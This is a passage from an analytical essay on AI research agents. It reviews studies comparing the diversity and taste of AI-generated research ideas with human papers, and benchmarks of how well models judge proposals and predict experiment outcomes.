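More variety among agents does not always improve results. *AI for Auto-Research* describes VirSci, a simulated research community that worked best with eight members, five rounds of discussion and a diversity setting of 50%. Its ideas averaged 5.24 for novelty, compared with 4.94 for a single-agent system, a small gain for a much more elaborate process.

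Asking a model for bolder ideas can even make its ideas less diverse. In a study of product ideas, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), varied personas and practical constraints made a model's ideas more diverse. But an agent that repeatedly revised ideas to make them bolder produced a much narrower set, with an average distance of 0.575 between ideas, compared with 0.739 when a person chose the problem and the model proposed the solution. Each revision may move different ideas towards the same standard kind of bold idea. Choosing different problems gives the ideas different starting points.

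Mixing language models also looks promising. Chen, Tong and colleagues found that proposals were more varied when three different models shared a discussion group, but the groups didn't carry out the research they proposed. It is still unknown whether a mixed team would find better methods than a team of copies of its strongest model. A weaker model might contribute unusual ideas and then implement them badly, so a fair test would have one model write the code for every idea.

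A developer could instead train a single model to have more varied ideas. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Its coverage of seven research paradigms rose from 0.738 to 0.943 on a scale of 0 to 1, equivalent to using about 1.4 more paradigms. Early in training, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen action with a less familiar one. Without these replacements, coverage was 0.099 lower, which suggests that the model had to try unfamiliar behaviour before training could reward it. Training addresses agents' shared, skewed preferences more directly than prompting does, but the study measured proposals, and a broader range need not contain a better one.

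### When variety pays

The best evidence that variety helps comes from the Meta prompt experiment and from fork-and-flush, because both compared the same language model on the same tasks. The August finding of no correlation is weaker evidence against a benefit, because it comes from comparing teams working on different problems.

Kitcher's model also suggests why variety might matter less on well-studied problems like those in August. Where a strong published method exists, the alternatives tend to have low ceilings, like method B at 0.02. But a team often can't tell in advance how low those ceilings are, so exploring at the start makes sense even if the variety turns out to be unnecessary.

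Variety also depends on how difficult the problem is. Cai and colleagues tested this with logic puzzles in which a model has to satisfy as many conditions as possible, and compared the results with those of a strong conventional solver. Independent runs differed most when the model did about half as well as the solver, and hardly differed when the puzzles were very easy or far too hard for the model. Running several attempts and keeping the best is useful only if the attempts can turn out differently, so it should help most on problems that an agent can partly solve.

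Some of that pattern comes from the scale, because runs with average scores close to 0 or 1 have little room to differ. The puzzles also measure variation in scores rather than in ideas. Still, Cai and colleagues expect the variation to persist as models improve, because people will give the models harder problems.

A team also needs enough time to develop its alternatives. An untuned method will usually lose to a tuned one, so a branch that gets only one attempt is mostly wasted. Fork-and-flush gives each branch about 6% of the budget, then returns to a single line of work. This schedule is close to the temporary variety that does well in the philosophers' models, and it explains how a team can benefit from exploration even if its idea entropy is low for much of the run.

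A few scheduled rounds of new branches are probably the best-supported precaution for a long run with a reliable score. The case for them is much weaker when the score is unreliable, as it was for the novel sycophancy method, because more branches then give the team more chances to pick a method that scores well without working well.

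## Are AI-written research ideas narrower than human ones?

The agents in the earlier experiments worked on one problem at a time, and their ideas were selected by score. Other researchers have asked models for ideas across many fields and, without carrying the ideas out, compared them with published papers. In the three largest comparisons, all from 2026, AI-written ideas were usually narrower than those in the papers. The gap was small by one measure and very large by another, and in one study it disappeared for models that reason before they answer.

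### How widely the ideas spread

Tang and Yang tested whether agents given recent papers on a topic propose ideas as varied as those of the researchers who work on it. They took papers from 12 fields, including medicine, physics and sociology, and grouped those that cite the same earlier work into 155 research areas. From these areas they drew 11,520 sets of five related papers. For each set, an agent read the titles and abstracts, then proposed a research question and a method.

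They tried five agent programs. The simplest answers a single prompt. The other four can also search a database of papers, and they develop the idea in different ways:

- AIScientist criticises and rewrites its idea over five rounds.
- ResearchAgent works out the problem, the method and the experiment in turn.
- Agent Laboratory stages a conversation between a postdoc and a PhD student.
- Co-Scientist holds a tournament between competing hypotheses.

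Each program ran on four open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, and on GPT-5.4 for a small sample. This produced 219,655 usable ideas.

Within a research area, the average distance between two AI ideas was 0.554, which is 7.5% less than the 0.599 between two human papers. The AI ideas were closer together in 11 of the 12 fields. In mathematics they were slightly more spread out than the papers, but the difference was small and could be due to chance.

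Shared source papers explain little of the gap, though they must make some AI ideas alike. Each set of five papers produced about 19 ideas, and an average area had about 74 sets, so only 1% or 2% of the pairs of ideas in an area came from the same set. Even if the two ideas in each of those pairs had been identical, they would have lowered the average distance by only about 0.01.

Using different agents makes the ideas somewhat more diverse. Two ideas from different programs were 0.572 apart on average, and two from different models were 0.570 apart. Mixing programs or models closes a little over a third of the gap.

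The gap was larger when Tang and Yang measured how far ideas move from their five starting papers. They compared the AI ideas with human papers that later cited at least one of the five. The average distance from the starting set was 0.322 for AI ideas and 0.410 for the human papers, and AI ideas stayed closer in every field. But a human paper may cite one of the five only for a dataset and study something quite different, while the agents had to build on all five. The simplest prompt includes an instruction to produce an idea "grounded in the literature above", so the AI ideas stayed close partly because the agents were following instructions.

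A bolder prompt moved ideas further from the starting papers but did not make them more varied. Agent Laboratory is prompted for something "unlike anything seen before", and its ideas were almost as far from the starting papers as the human ones (0.382), but they were also the most alike of any program's (0.541). This is probably because the program was built for machine-learning research. It is prompted to specify which machine-learning models to use even when the topic is parasite ecology, and plans to train a model resemble each other even though they differ from most papers on parasites.

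GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, produced the narrowest ideas, scoring 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. But it made only 2,400 attempts, all based on papers from 2022. If each set went to all five programs, about one pair in six shared a starting point, which may make the model's ideas look narrower than they are.

Tang and Yang also estimated how influential the ideas might be, using the citations of the 20 most similar human papers. AI ideas scored 0.387 and later human papers 0.492. GPT-5.4 was the exception, with its ideas scoring 0.472 against 0.464 for human papers. The estimate is weak evidence either way, because in a test on human papers its correlation with a paper's own citations was only 0.155.

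Their last measure was the share of the following year's most common keywords that a set of ideas covered. AI ideas covered 28.5%, and later human papers covered 36.5%. This suggests the agents were worse at anticipating where a field was going, but it is weak evidence about breadth, because unconventional ideas would miss the popular keywords too.

### New methods for old questions

Because a distance of 0.554 doesn't show what the ideas have in common, Tang and Yang had a model compare each idea's question and method with those in its five starting papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a new question, while 90.4% had a new method. New questions were more common in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences.

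One of their examples starts from five papers on graph neural networks, models for data arranged as a network, such as the atoms in a molecule. The first paper uses random walks, or chance paths through the network, to relate points that are far apart. Others use a polynomial form of attention and a matrix of how labels relate across the whole network. ResearchAgent proposed "PolyWalk-LR", one model that combines random walks, polynomial attention, a label matrix and ordinary message passing between neighbours.

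The other four programs generated ideas called PolyWalker, PolyDiff-GNN, AdaptiveWalk-GNN and GraphMamba. All five ideas address the first paper's problem, and most recombine parts from the set. Any one of them might be a reasonable project, but they are too similar to count as five different projects.

Tang and Yang didn't apply the same test to later human papers, so there is no human figure to compare with the 10.5%. Most published research may also bring a new method to an old question. The labels are uncertain too. When three models judged the ideas independently, all three agreed on whether the question was new in only 74% of cases, which is a lot of disagreement given that only about one idea in ten asks a new question.

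Chen, Zhao and Cohan compare the kinds of research ideas that models and people produce. They collected 11,683 papers, about half from three leading machine-learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*, which mostly covers the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model identified about six earlier works that most directly shaped its main idea. Other models then read the titles and abstracts of those works and proposed their own ideas without seeing the original paper.

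A labelling model classified every idea by motivation and by method, with seven categories for each. The motivation categories were the kinds of gap an idea could respond to: a contradiction, a missing explanation, assumptions that are too narrow, missing evidence, separate literatures that someone could connect, a risk of failure, and a shortage of resources. The method categories included proving something formally, measuring something, building a system, and combining existing approaches.

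Connecting separate literatures motivated 12% of the human papers and 47% to 64% of the ideas from models in their standard settings. The table gives this share for several models, and the normalised entropy of all seven motivations.

| Source of ideas | Connecting literatures, machine learning | Entropy, machine learning | Connecting literatures, *Nature Communications* | Entropy, *Nature Communications* |
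|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 14.0% | 0.95 | 10.2% | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7% | 0.70 | 35.2% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8% | 0.68 | 34.5% | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.5% | 0.54 | 38.1% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.9% | 0.53 | 54.2% | 0.53 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.3% | 0.38 | 45.2% | 0.59 |

In machine learning, the human papers are as varied as an even spread across 6.4 of the seven motivations. The figure is 3.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.1 for GPT-OSS-120B. The gap is much smaller for *Nature Communications*, partly because the human papers there are less evenly spread.

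The models' methods were more varied than their motivations. For machine learning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a normalised entropy of 0.90 for methods, not far below the human 0.97. Tang and Yang found a similar contrast between new methods and old questions. The narrowing seems greatest when someone decides what is worth working on.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan also summarized each idea in one sentence, for both the human papers and two models (Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), and compared the main verbs. The verb was "integrate" in 34% of the models' ideas and 2% of the human ones. People more often proposed replacing something (9%, against 1% for the models), for example by removing one faulty part of an existing method.

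Ideas can be formulaic without being vague. The labelling model rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more specific than the human ones and slightly less generic in wording.

The original prompt may have encouraged the models to connect literatures, since it described the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas from existing literature". When the researchers tried more neutral wording, the number of ideas that connected literatures fell from 5,807 to 5,247 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 6,094 to 6,368 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both models connected literatures more often when given summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts.

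Neither change alters the task itself. A model given six papers and asked for one idea will naturally look for something that links them. The human authors had read far more than six papers, and many could also draw on their own failed experiments and unfinished projects. The model that chose the six papers also worked backwards from the finished human paper, so the set was bound to suit the human idea. A fair test would give human researchers the same six abstracts and ask them for one idea. They might well connect literatures in more than 12% of cases, though probably not as often as the models.

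### Do reasoning models have more varied ideas?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Chen, Zhao and Cohan tested how this affects research ideas by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. With reasoning on, the share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that connected literatures rose from 50% to 71%, but the ideas' motivations became less varied, with normalised entropy falling from 0.66 to 0.48. The changes were smaller for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the share rose from 52% to 59% and entropy fell from 0.68 to 0.62.

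Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted before journal review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They used the model o3-mini to extract each paper's background, the puzzle its authors set out to solve, and the authors' hypotheses. They discarded any background or puzzle that came too close to revealing the hypotheses. They then asked 26 models to propose as many hypotheses for each puzzle as the paper's authors had.

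To measure diversity, they took the embedding of each hypothesis and subtracted the embedding of its puzzle, leaving a remainder that represents what the hypothesis adds. They compressed these remainders to two or three dimensions and calculated how widely each source's hypotheses scattered. The 19 models without reasoning produced similar hypotheses. Hypotheses from the seven reasoning models scattered more widely (0.15 compared with 0.09 in one version of the analysis), and their scatter did not differ significantly from that of the human authors' hypotheses.

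The models Bao and colleagues compared differ in more than reasoning. Five of the seven reasoning models come from OpenAI, while the non-reasoning models include several very small ones from other companies. The researchers report that size alone doesn't explain the result, but switching reasoning on and off in one model is a cleaner test of its effect.

The match with human authors is also less certain than the contrast between the two groups of models. The researchers treated all the human authors as a single source, so they had only one human value to compare with seven, and only a large difference would have been statistically significant. For several other findings of no difference, they ran equivalence tests, which can show that any difference is small, but they don't report one for diversity. The human hypotheses had also passed through o3-mini, one of the seven reasoning models, and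 its phrasing may have made the human and model hypotheses look more alike.

Both results could be right, because the two studies left different parts of the work to the models. Bao and colleagues gave the models a different puzzle for each paper, and people had already found those puzzles. Chen, Zhao and Cohan asked the models to find the research gap themselves, and this is the step where the models' ideas were most uniform.

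The two studies also measure different things. Embeddings mostly capture what a hypothesis is about, while a list of motivations captures what type of idea it is. Reasoning could plausibly make the content more varied and the types less varied, if longer reasoning leads a model to find more specific details but return more often to the same kind of idea.

Tang and Yang also used embeddings but found AI ideas narrower than human ones. However, they compared ideas within a research area and let the agent choose the question. Most of the AI ideas they studied came from small open models.

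### Hypotheses that nothing will happen

The hypotheses that Bao and colleagues collected include substantive null hypotheses, which predict that an effect people expect is absent and are a clear example of ideas that embeddings miss. One of their illustrations concerns how the political mix of posts in a social media feed affects users' feelings about the opposing party over six months. The human hypothesis is that changing the mix makes no difference, because hostility between parties comes from stable identities. GPT-4o's hypothesis is that more posts from the other side reduce hostility, and o3's is that they reduce it among weak partisans and increase it among strong ones.

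People rarely propose null hypotheses, but every model proposed them far less often. In a sample of 10,000 papers, 103 contained one from the authors, while the highest count for any model was 33, from Llama 3.1 8B. Reasoning models had some of the lowest counts, with five for DeepSeek-R1, two for o3 and one for o1. The models whose hypotheses looked as varied as the human ones therefore almost never proposed a null hypothesis. Their average scatter hardly reflects this, because null hypotheses make up only about 1% of the total.

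Longer extracts from the papers made no consistent difference, and neither did letting a model search the web, so a lack of information does not fully explain the models' results. In 90.6% of the cases where authors had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models proposed one.

Models probably propose few null hypotheses partly because journals, which supply much of the literature they learned from, publish few null results. Preference training may contribute by making models too agreeable, but the evidence is mixed. The chat versions of Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3B proposed 71% and 91% fewer null hypotheses than their base versions, while the chat version of OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more. The prompt may also have discouraged null hypotheses by asking for ones that were "publishable, novel, and feasible", since null results are hard to publish.

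The human figure may be too high or too low, because the hypotheses come from finished papers. People sometimes rewrite a hypothesis after seeing the results, so an author who found no effect may claim to have expected none. A model that hasn't seen the data can't do this. But many researchers who find no effect never publish, so the sample may also be missing null hypotheses that people started with. Nobody knows which error is larger, but hindsight would have to account for most of the human null hypotheses to remove the gap.

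### Which ideas scientists would pursue

Varied suggestions broaden research only if someone follows them up. Bao and colleagues therefore sent each author five AI-generated hypotheses based on the author's own paper. Authors rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and how willing they were to pursue it. Of about 112,000 people invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

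Authors cared most about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true. When an author rated one hypothesis a point higher than another for probability, their willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Authors were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel. Social scientists put less weight on probability than biologists and medical researchers did.

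These preferences could narrow research even if the models' suggestions were as varied as human ideas. Bao and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for why they see signs of contraction in 39 million published papers even though reasoning models produce diverse ideas. But the scientists who judged the hypotheses had already finished the study in question. They knew which hypotheses their data supported, so it isn't surprising that they found similar ones probable and feasible. Scientists choosing a new project might be more adventurous.

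More highly cited scientists were slightly less willing to pursue the hypotheses, by 0.16 points from the bottom to the top of their field's citation ranking. They did not rate the hypotheses less novel, feasible or likely. This suggests that they are somewhat reluctant to use ideas because they come from AI, but established researchers may also need new ideas less.

The ratings can't show whether AI ideas are better or worse than human ones. The authors knew that a model had written every hypothesis, and they rated no human hypotheses for comparison.

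### Are published papers a fair comparison?

All three studies compare first drafts from models with published human ideas that had gone through a long selection process. Researchers had chosen each one over other ideas, carried it out and, except for preprints, got it past reviewers. The AI ideas went straight from the model into the dataset.

This selection probably makes human ideas look more varied than they were at the start. If nine research groups have the same idea and one publishes first, several of the others will change their plans or give up, so the literature contains only one or two versions of the idea. When nine AI agents have the same idea, all nine versions are counted. Selection can also make human ideas look less varied, because reviewers and funders may favour fashionable topics. Researchers could measure the effect by comparing AI ideas with rejected papers or unfunded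 grant proposals, which are closer to people's unfiltered ideas.

The human papers also come from thousands of teams with different training, equipment and past failures, while the AI ideas in each study come from between five and 26 models. Tang and Yang's agents wrote about 1,400 proposals per area, and a single laboratory that wrote that many on one topic would repeat itself too. The comparison is therefore a poor test of whether a model has a narrower imagination than a researcher. It is more useful as evidence of what might happen if thousands of teams took their ideas from the same few models, which is what worries Tang and Yang.

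In practice, though, those teams would add their own data, results and hunches to their prompts, so their ideas would differ more than the ones in these experiments. In all three studies, the models worked from summaries of public papers, and nothing else distinguished one request from another.

Differences in prose style probably have a limited effect on these comparisons. Tang and Yang had one model restate every idea and every human abstract as a research question and a method before calculating distances. This removes much of the difference in style, though it may also remove details that made some ideas distinctive. Chen, Zhao and Cohan avoid embeddings in their main results, but their categories could still reflect how an idea is presented. A model may write that two literatures "remain disconnected" where a person with the same idea would write that an existing method fails. Some of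 the gap in motivations could then come from how ideas are introduced. The gap in verbs is harder to explain this way, because replacing a component is different work from integrating two methods.

Some of the models were probably trained on the later human papers, which should have made their ideas more like human ones, so the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

None of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Bao and colleagues mainly used models from 2024 and 2025, and most of the ideas that Tang and Yang analysed came from models small enough to run on a single machine. Chen, Zhao and Cohan used more capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the least formulaic. But larger models weren't reliably less formulaic. GPT-OSS-120B connected literatures more often than the 20-billion-parameter version, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so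 more often than the smaller Flash. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but these results give no strong reason to expect that more capability would close it without changes to training or prompting.

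## Can AI systems tell which directions are worth pursuing?

Varied ideas are of little use to a team that can't tell which ones deserve an experiment. Researchers call this judgement taste. *TastyBench* (2025), an early attempt to measure taste, separates strategic taste (choosing the problem) from tactical taste (choosing how to approach it). Later tests either compare agents' proposals with the work people went on to publish or have models judge ideas before anyone has carried them out.

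### Proposals from 2025, papers from 2026

Zhong, Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built *IdeaTaste* to make the first kind of comparison. They collected the literature of four areas up to the end of 2025: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. Agents based on six models could search only this literature, and they wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared these proposals with 11,566 papers that appeared in the same areas between January and August 2026.

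Each agent had 20 steps to search, read and write one proposal. In the main experiment, each model wrote 300 proposals per area in each of four conditions:

- **No topic.** The agent knew only that it was a researcher in the area.
- **Assigned topic.** The agent received a topic but chose the problem itself.
- **Map of the field.** The agent saw the area's hundred most common tasks, methods and pairings of the two, with the share of 2025 papers on each.
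- **Sight of other proposals.** The agent received a topic, and in the second of two rounds it could look up what agents had written in the first.

The researchers score citation matching by pairing each proposal with the 2026 paper whose reference list overlaps most with its own, and each 2026 paper with its closest proposal. The score is high only if both sets of overlaps are large. For idea matching, a model summarises every document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A second model compares each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals and marks the headings on which at least one proposal matches the paper.

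The rarer a shared feature is, the more it counts. In machine learning systems, 28% of the human papers share a problem with a similar human paper but only 4% share an approach, so a shared approach counts about two and a half times as much as a shared problem.

Idea diversity is the weighted share of a proposal's headings that no similar proposal in the set matches. Citation diversity is high when proposals cite many papers and don't all cite the same ones. The researchers also scored the 2026 papers against each other, which gives a human baseline for all four measures.

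On average, agents reached about 26% of the human level on citation matching and 18% on idea matching. The human level is itself low. The 2026 papers covered about 12% of each other's ideas by this measure, and the agents covered about 2%. The scores for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in automated research show how little the conditions changed this:

| | Idea matching | Idea diversity | Citation matching | Citation diversity |
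|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers | 10.5% | 87.5% | 18.5% | 21.7% |
| No topic | 2.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Assigned topic | 2.1% | 62.2% | 6.6% | 20.2% |
| Map of the field | 2.1% | 9.9% | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| Sight of other proposals | 2.3% | 63.3% | 6.3% | 20.6% |

Assigning a topic made the proposals far more varied but no closer to the later human work. When the researchers repeated some of the runs, matching scores changed by at most 0.44 points and diversity scores by at most 2.2, so the rise in diversity is real, but the differences in idea matching are probably noise.

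The comparison favours the human level, because each paper can match any of thousands of other papers but only 300 proposals. The researchers therefore made some sets of proposals 3.8 to 17 times larger, until there were as many proposals as papers. Matching rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level. They tried this with only two of the models, but set size clearly isn't the main reason for the gap. Timing may explain some of it, since someone publishing in August 2026 could have read work from that spring and the agents could not.

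### The same problem with a different solution

One of the researchers' examples concerns mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A device with little memory can hold only some experts in memory and has to fetch the rest from slow storage. In the human paper, Zhu and colleagues retrain the router to choose recently used experts more often, so the device fetches less often.

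An agent running Qwen3.8-27B found the same problem but proposed leaving the model unchanged, using the prompt's topic to guess which experts it would need, and fetching them in advance. Another agent running Qwen3.8-27B proposed retraining the router to reuse experts, so Qwen3.8-27B can come up with the human solution. The prefetching idea isn't obviously worse, and the benchmark doesn't involve building either one. The researchers chose their examples for clarity, so the examples don't show how often agents miss the human approach.

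The researchers conclude that agents find the directions a community works on but not the concrete approaches it takes. I think this overstates how well agents find directions, because it relies partly on broad labels such as "agent benchmarking". In automated research, agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash that could see other proposals covered 94% of the human papers' use of task labels and 91% of their use of method labels, but only half of their use of task and method pairings.

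The gap appears sooner when the comparison uses specific problems. With assigned topics in the same area, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 18% of the human level on problems, 10% on approaches and 3% on research plans, while Llama 4 Scout stayed at roughly a third on all three. Agents miss most of the problems people chose, and agents using at least one of these models do even worse on the details.

### Does a good idea have to resemble human work?

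A benchmark that rewards resemblance to human papers would penalise a proposal that matches none of them, even though it might be original. The researchers accept that matching measures agreement with a community's choices, not scientific merit. In their results, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models but got the lowest ratings from reviewers.

Vagueness may explain this, since a broadly stated problem matches many papers. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in models' predictions of a community's next ideas. The older Qwen2.5 outscored GPT-4.1, which outscored the newer Qwen3.5. Qwen2.5's forecasts were also broader, although the study couldn't establish how much that helped its score.

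*IdeaTaste* used a blind review to test whether unmatched proposals are overlooked opportunities. Eleven people with reviewing experience assessed 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers, and each document received two reviews. Reviewers placed each document's chance of success in one of five bands. These bands were then converted to scores from 0 to 100, so the scores are not probabilities.

| | Expected success | Overall rating |
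|---|---|---|
| Papers that match a proposal | 69.0 | 50.0 |
| Papers with no match | 72.4 | 49.0 |
| Proposals that match a paper | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| Proposals with no match | 46.6 | 37.9 |

Reviewers thought the unmatched proposals least likely to succeed, which counts against the idea that they are good ideas others have overlooked. But matched and unmatched proposals differ by less than a third of the distance between neighbouring bands, and each group has only 48 proposals. The groups' overall ratings are almost the same. Reviewers may also doubt an unconventional idea simply because they haven't seen anything like it work.

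The larger gap between proposals and papers has other possible causes. Reviewers saw each document's abstract, and the abstract of a finished paper often reports that the method worked. The review was also only partly blind, since reviewers labelled the document as AI-generated in 86% of the reviews of AI proposals, compared with 39% of the reviews of papers. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed.

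The results may not hold for the strongest models. The researchers tested Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon, but not GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. Within the tested group, newer models didn't match more human ideas than older ones, so a stronger model wouldn't necessarily score higher, though it might write better proposals. Reviewers rated DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals slightly above the human papers on soundness and clearly above them on contribution, but they saw only 16 of the proposals.

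### Asking models to judge proposals

Even expert ratings can mislead. In a study published in 2025 by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, researchers judging blind rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) recounts that the model's advantage disappeared when researchers later carried out ideas from that study. Some weaknesses apparently show only when someone tries to make an idea work. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model in the first study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was less convincing at judging proposals than at writing them.

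More recent models still struggle to predict which proposals experts will prefer. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time.

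Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the proposal pairs, and none of the other models did clearly better than guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this.

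Before Baig and colleagues added the discussions and kept only confident judgements, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models couldn't search the web. The benchmark therefore measures how well models predict quick expert opinions in clear-cut cases, which is a different task from choosing between two good proposals after a week of reading.

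A more basic form of judgement is recognising when an experiment can't answer the question it is meant to address. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,099 proposals extracted, without results, from papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Based on the reviewers' soundness scores, 641 were labelled sound and 458 unsound. With an ordinary prompt, 12 models approved on average 74% of the unsound proposals and 92% of the sound ones. A stricter prompt reduced approval of unsound proposals to 20%, but it also reduced approval of sound ones to 36%.

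With the strict prompt, the models approved fewer proposals but were no more accurate. Their accuracy, averaged equally over sound and unsound proposals, was 59% with the ordinary prompt and 58% with the strict one, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the conference reviewers had seen the results and the models had not. But experts who saw only the proposals labelled 327 of them, and the models still approved 65% of those the experts called unsound.

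### Predicting what an experiment will show

Models are better at predicting whether a change will raise a score. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), models proposed and ran 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions. Five models predicted the new score from the old score, the idea and the code. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction of the change right for 82% of ideas, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49).

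Under a simple bell-curve model, the idea a judge ranks first beats the average idea by √R² times as much as the best idea does, on average. This fraction is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3, the weakest model. A team that can run only one of a dozen ideas would do far better with Opus 5.5's choice than with a random one.

Choosing among real research ideas may be harder than this test. Bansal and colleagues spread out the outcomes by requesting that half of the changes make the score worse. A research agent has to choose among ideas that are all meant to help, and whose outcomes probably differ less.

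Bao and colleagues found that AI judges favour AI-written hypotheses. This bias would be a problem for agents choosing among their own ideas. Bansal and colleagues found no such bias when models predicted scores, perhaps because a number leaves less room for preferences about style.

Kanke tested whether agents can rank their own experiments when the goal is a useful finding instead of a higher score. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, each model proposed and ranked five small experiments, once as a single agent and once as a team. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models judged the results.

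The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The agent's first choice was the experiment the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. However, the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well. The agent's choice matched the judges' top experiment 3 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval −8 to 15).

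Agents tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank them highly. On one paper, all eight runs of the four larger models began with the same check of a mathematical argument. When the models ranked other agents' experiments, their first choice was also less likely than a random pick to both be non-obvious and go beyond the paper. If teams used such rankings to decide what to run, the selection would narrow the research even if the proposals were varied.

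AI models judged the value of the results, and they too ranked obvious follow-ups higher, so the study can't show that the unusual experiments were better. It also has no human baseline, and people might rank the obvious experiment first too. Sometimes they would be right to, since checking a paper's main claim before building on it is good practice.

### Could cheap experiments replace taste?

In its account of the April experiment, Anthropic suggests that agents may not need much taste if they can run many cheap experiments, which might "brute force" findings that a researcher with excellent taste would have reached directly. Wen and colleagues go further and question whether taste is needed at all, if it means only picking directions that turn out well. They note that an elegant method for estimating which labels are correct might do worse than simple self-distillation.

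A simple calculation shows when this could be true. If each idea has a chance p of working and the ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n ideas works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Running more experiments is a reasonable substitute for good taste only when experiments are cheap. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a team needs 230 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. If good taste raises the chance per attempt to 10%, the team needs 22. Kanke's small experiments cost about $3 each when a single agent proposed them, so the 208 extra attempts would add a little over $600. If each attempt were a training run costing $1 million, they would add $208 million.

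It also needs a test that rarely passes a bad idea. Suppose the test wrongly passes 5% of the ideas that don't work. The team making 230 attempts would get about two real successes and 11 false ones, while the team with better taste would get two real successes and one false one. Taste keeps many bad ideas from reaching the test, so it would still help if the bottleneck moved from generating ideas to evaluating them, as Anthropic accepts it may.

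The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but they aren't when agents converge on one method family. Assigning directions can restore some variety. But in *IdeaTaste*, agents didn't come close to the work people chose, even when they were assigned topics or generated many more proposals. If a model almost never proposes the best approach, thousands more samples may not produce it.

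Agents can also use judgement after an experiment has started, when they have more evidence than a proposal provides. Wen and colleagues point out that if a method scores badly because training became unstable, an agent can find the fault in the training logs, change the settings and try again. This reduces the need to predict success, provided the first test uses few resources.

David Demitri Africa lists five things that determine how quickly AI can automate a research task: how easily someone can check the output, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback comes, how much training data exists and how many fields the work has to combine. Brute force also depends on easy checking, a well-specified task and fast feedback. The April problem had all three, because a server could score any method on a clearly defined task within hours. Research on the risks of future AI systems often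 has none of them, so a team has to choose directions without a score it can use to correct its mistakes.

Between those extremes, a team can use a model's predictions to decide which experiments to run first. It could also run a few low-ranked experiments chosen at random, to guard against the preference for obvious ideas that Kanke observed. Their results would show how often the ranking discards good experiments, which none of these benchmarks has measured for a team with a real budget.

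## Have AI research systems produced unconventional results?

Most of the tests so far judged ideas before anyone knew where they would lead. In 2026, AI systems completed a large amount of research, including work on problems that had been open for decades. A result can be new because it answers a known question, uses a new method, or raises a new question. AI systems have produced many new answers, and experts consider some of the methods inventive, but people chose the questions in the best-documented cases.

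### A counterexample without an explanation

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers, like (x, y, z), into another by adding and multiplying them. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near a point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map is reversible near that point, because nearby inputs all give different outputs.

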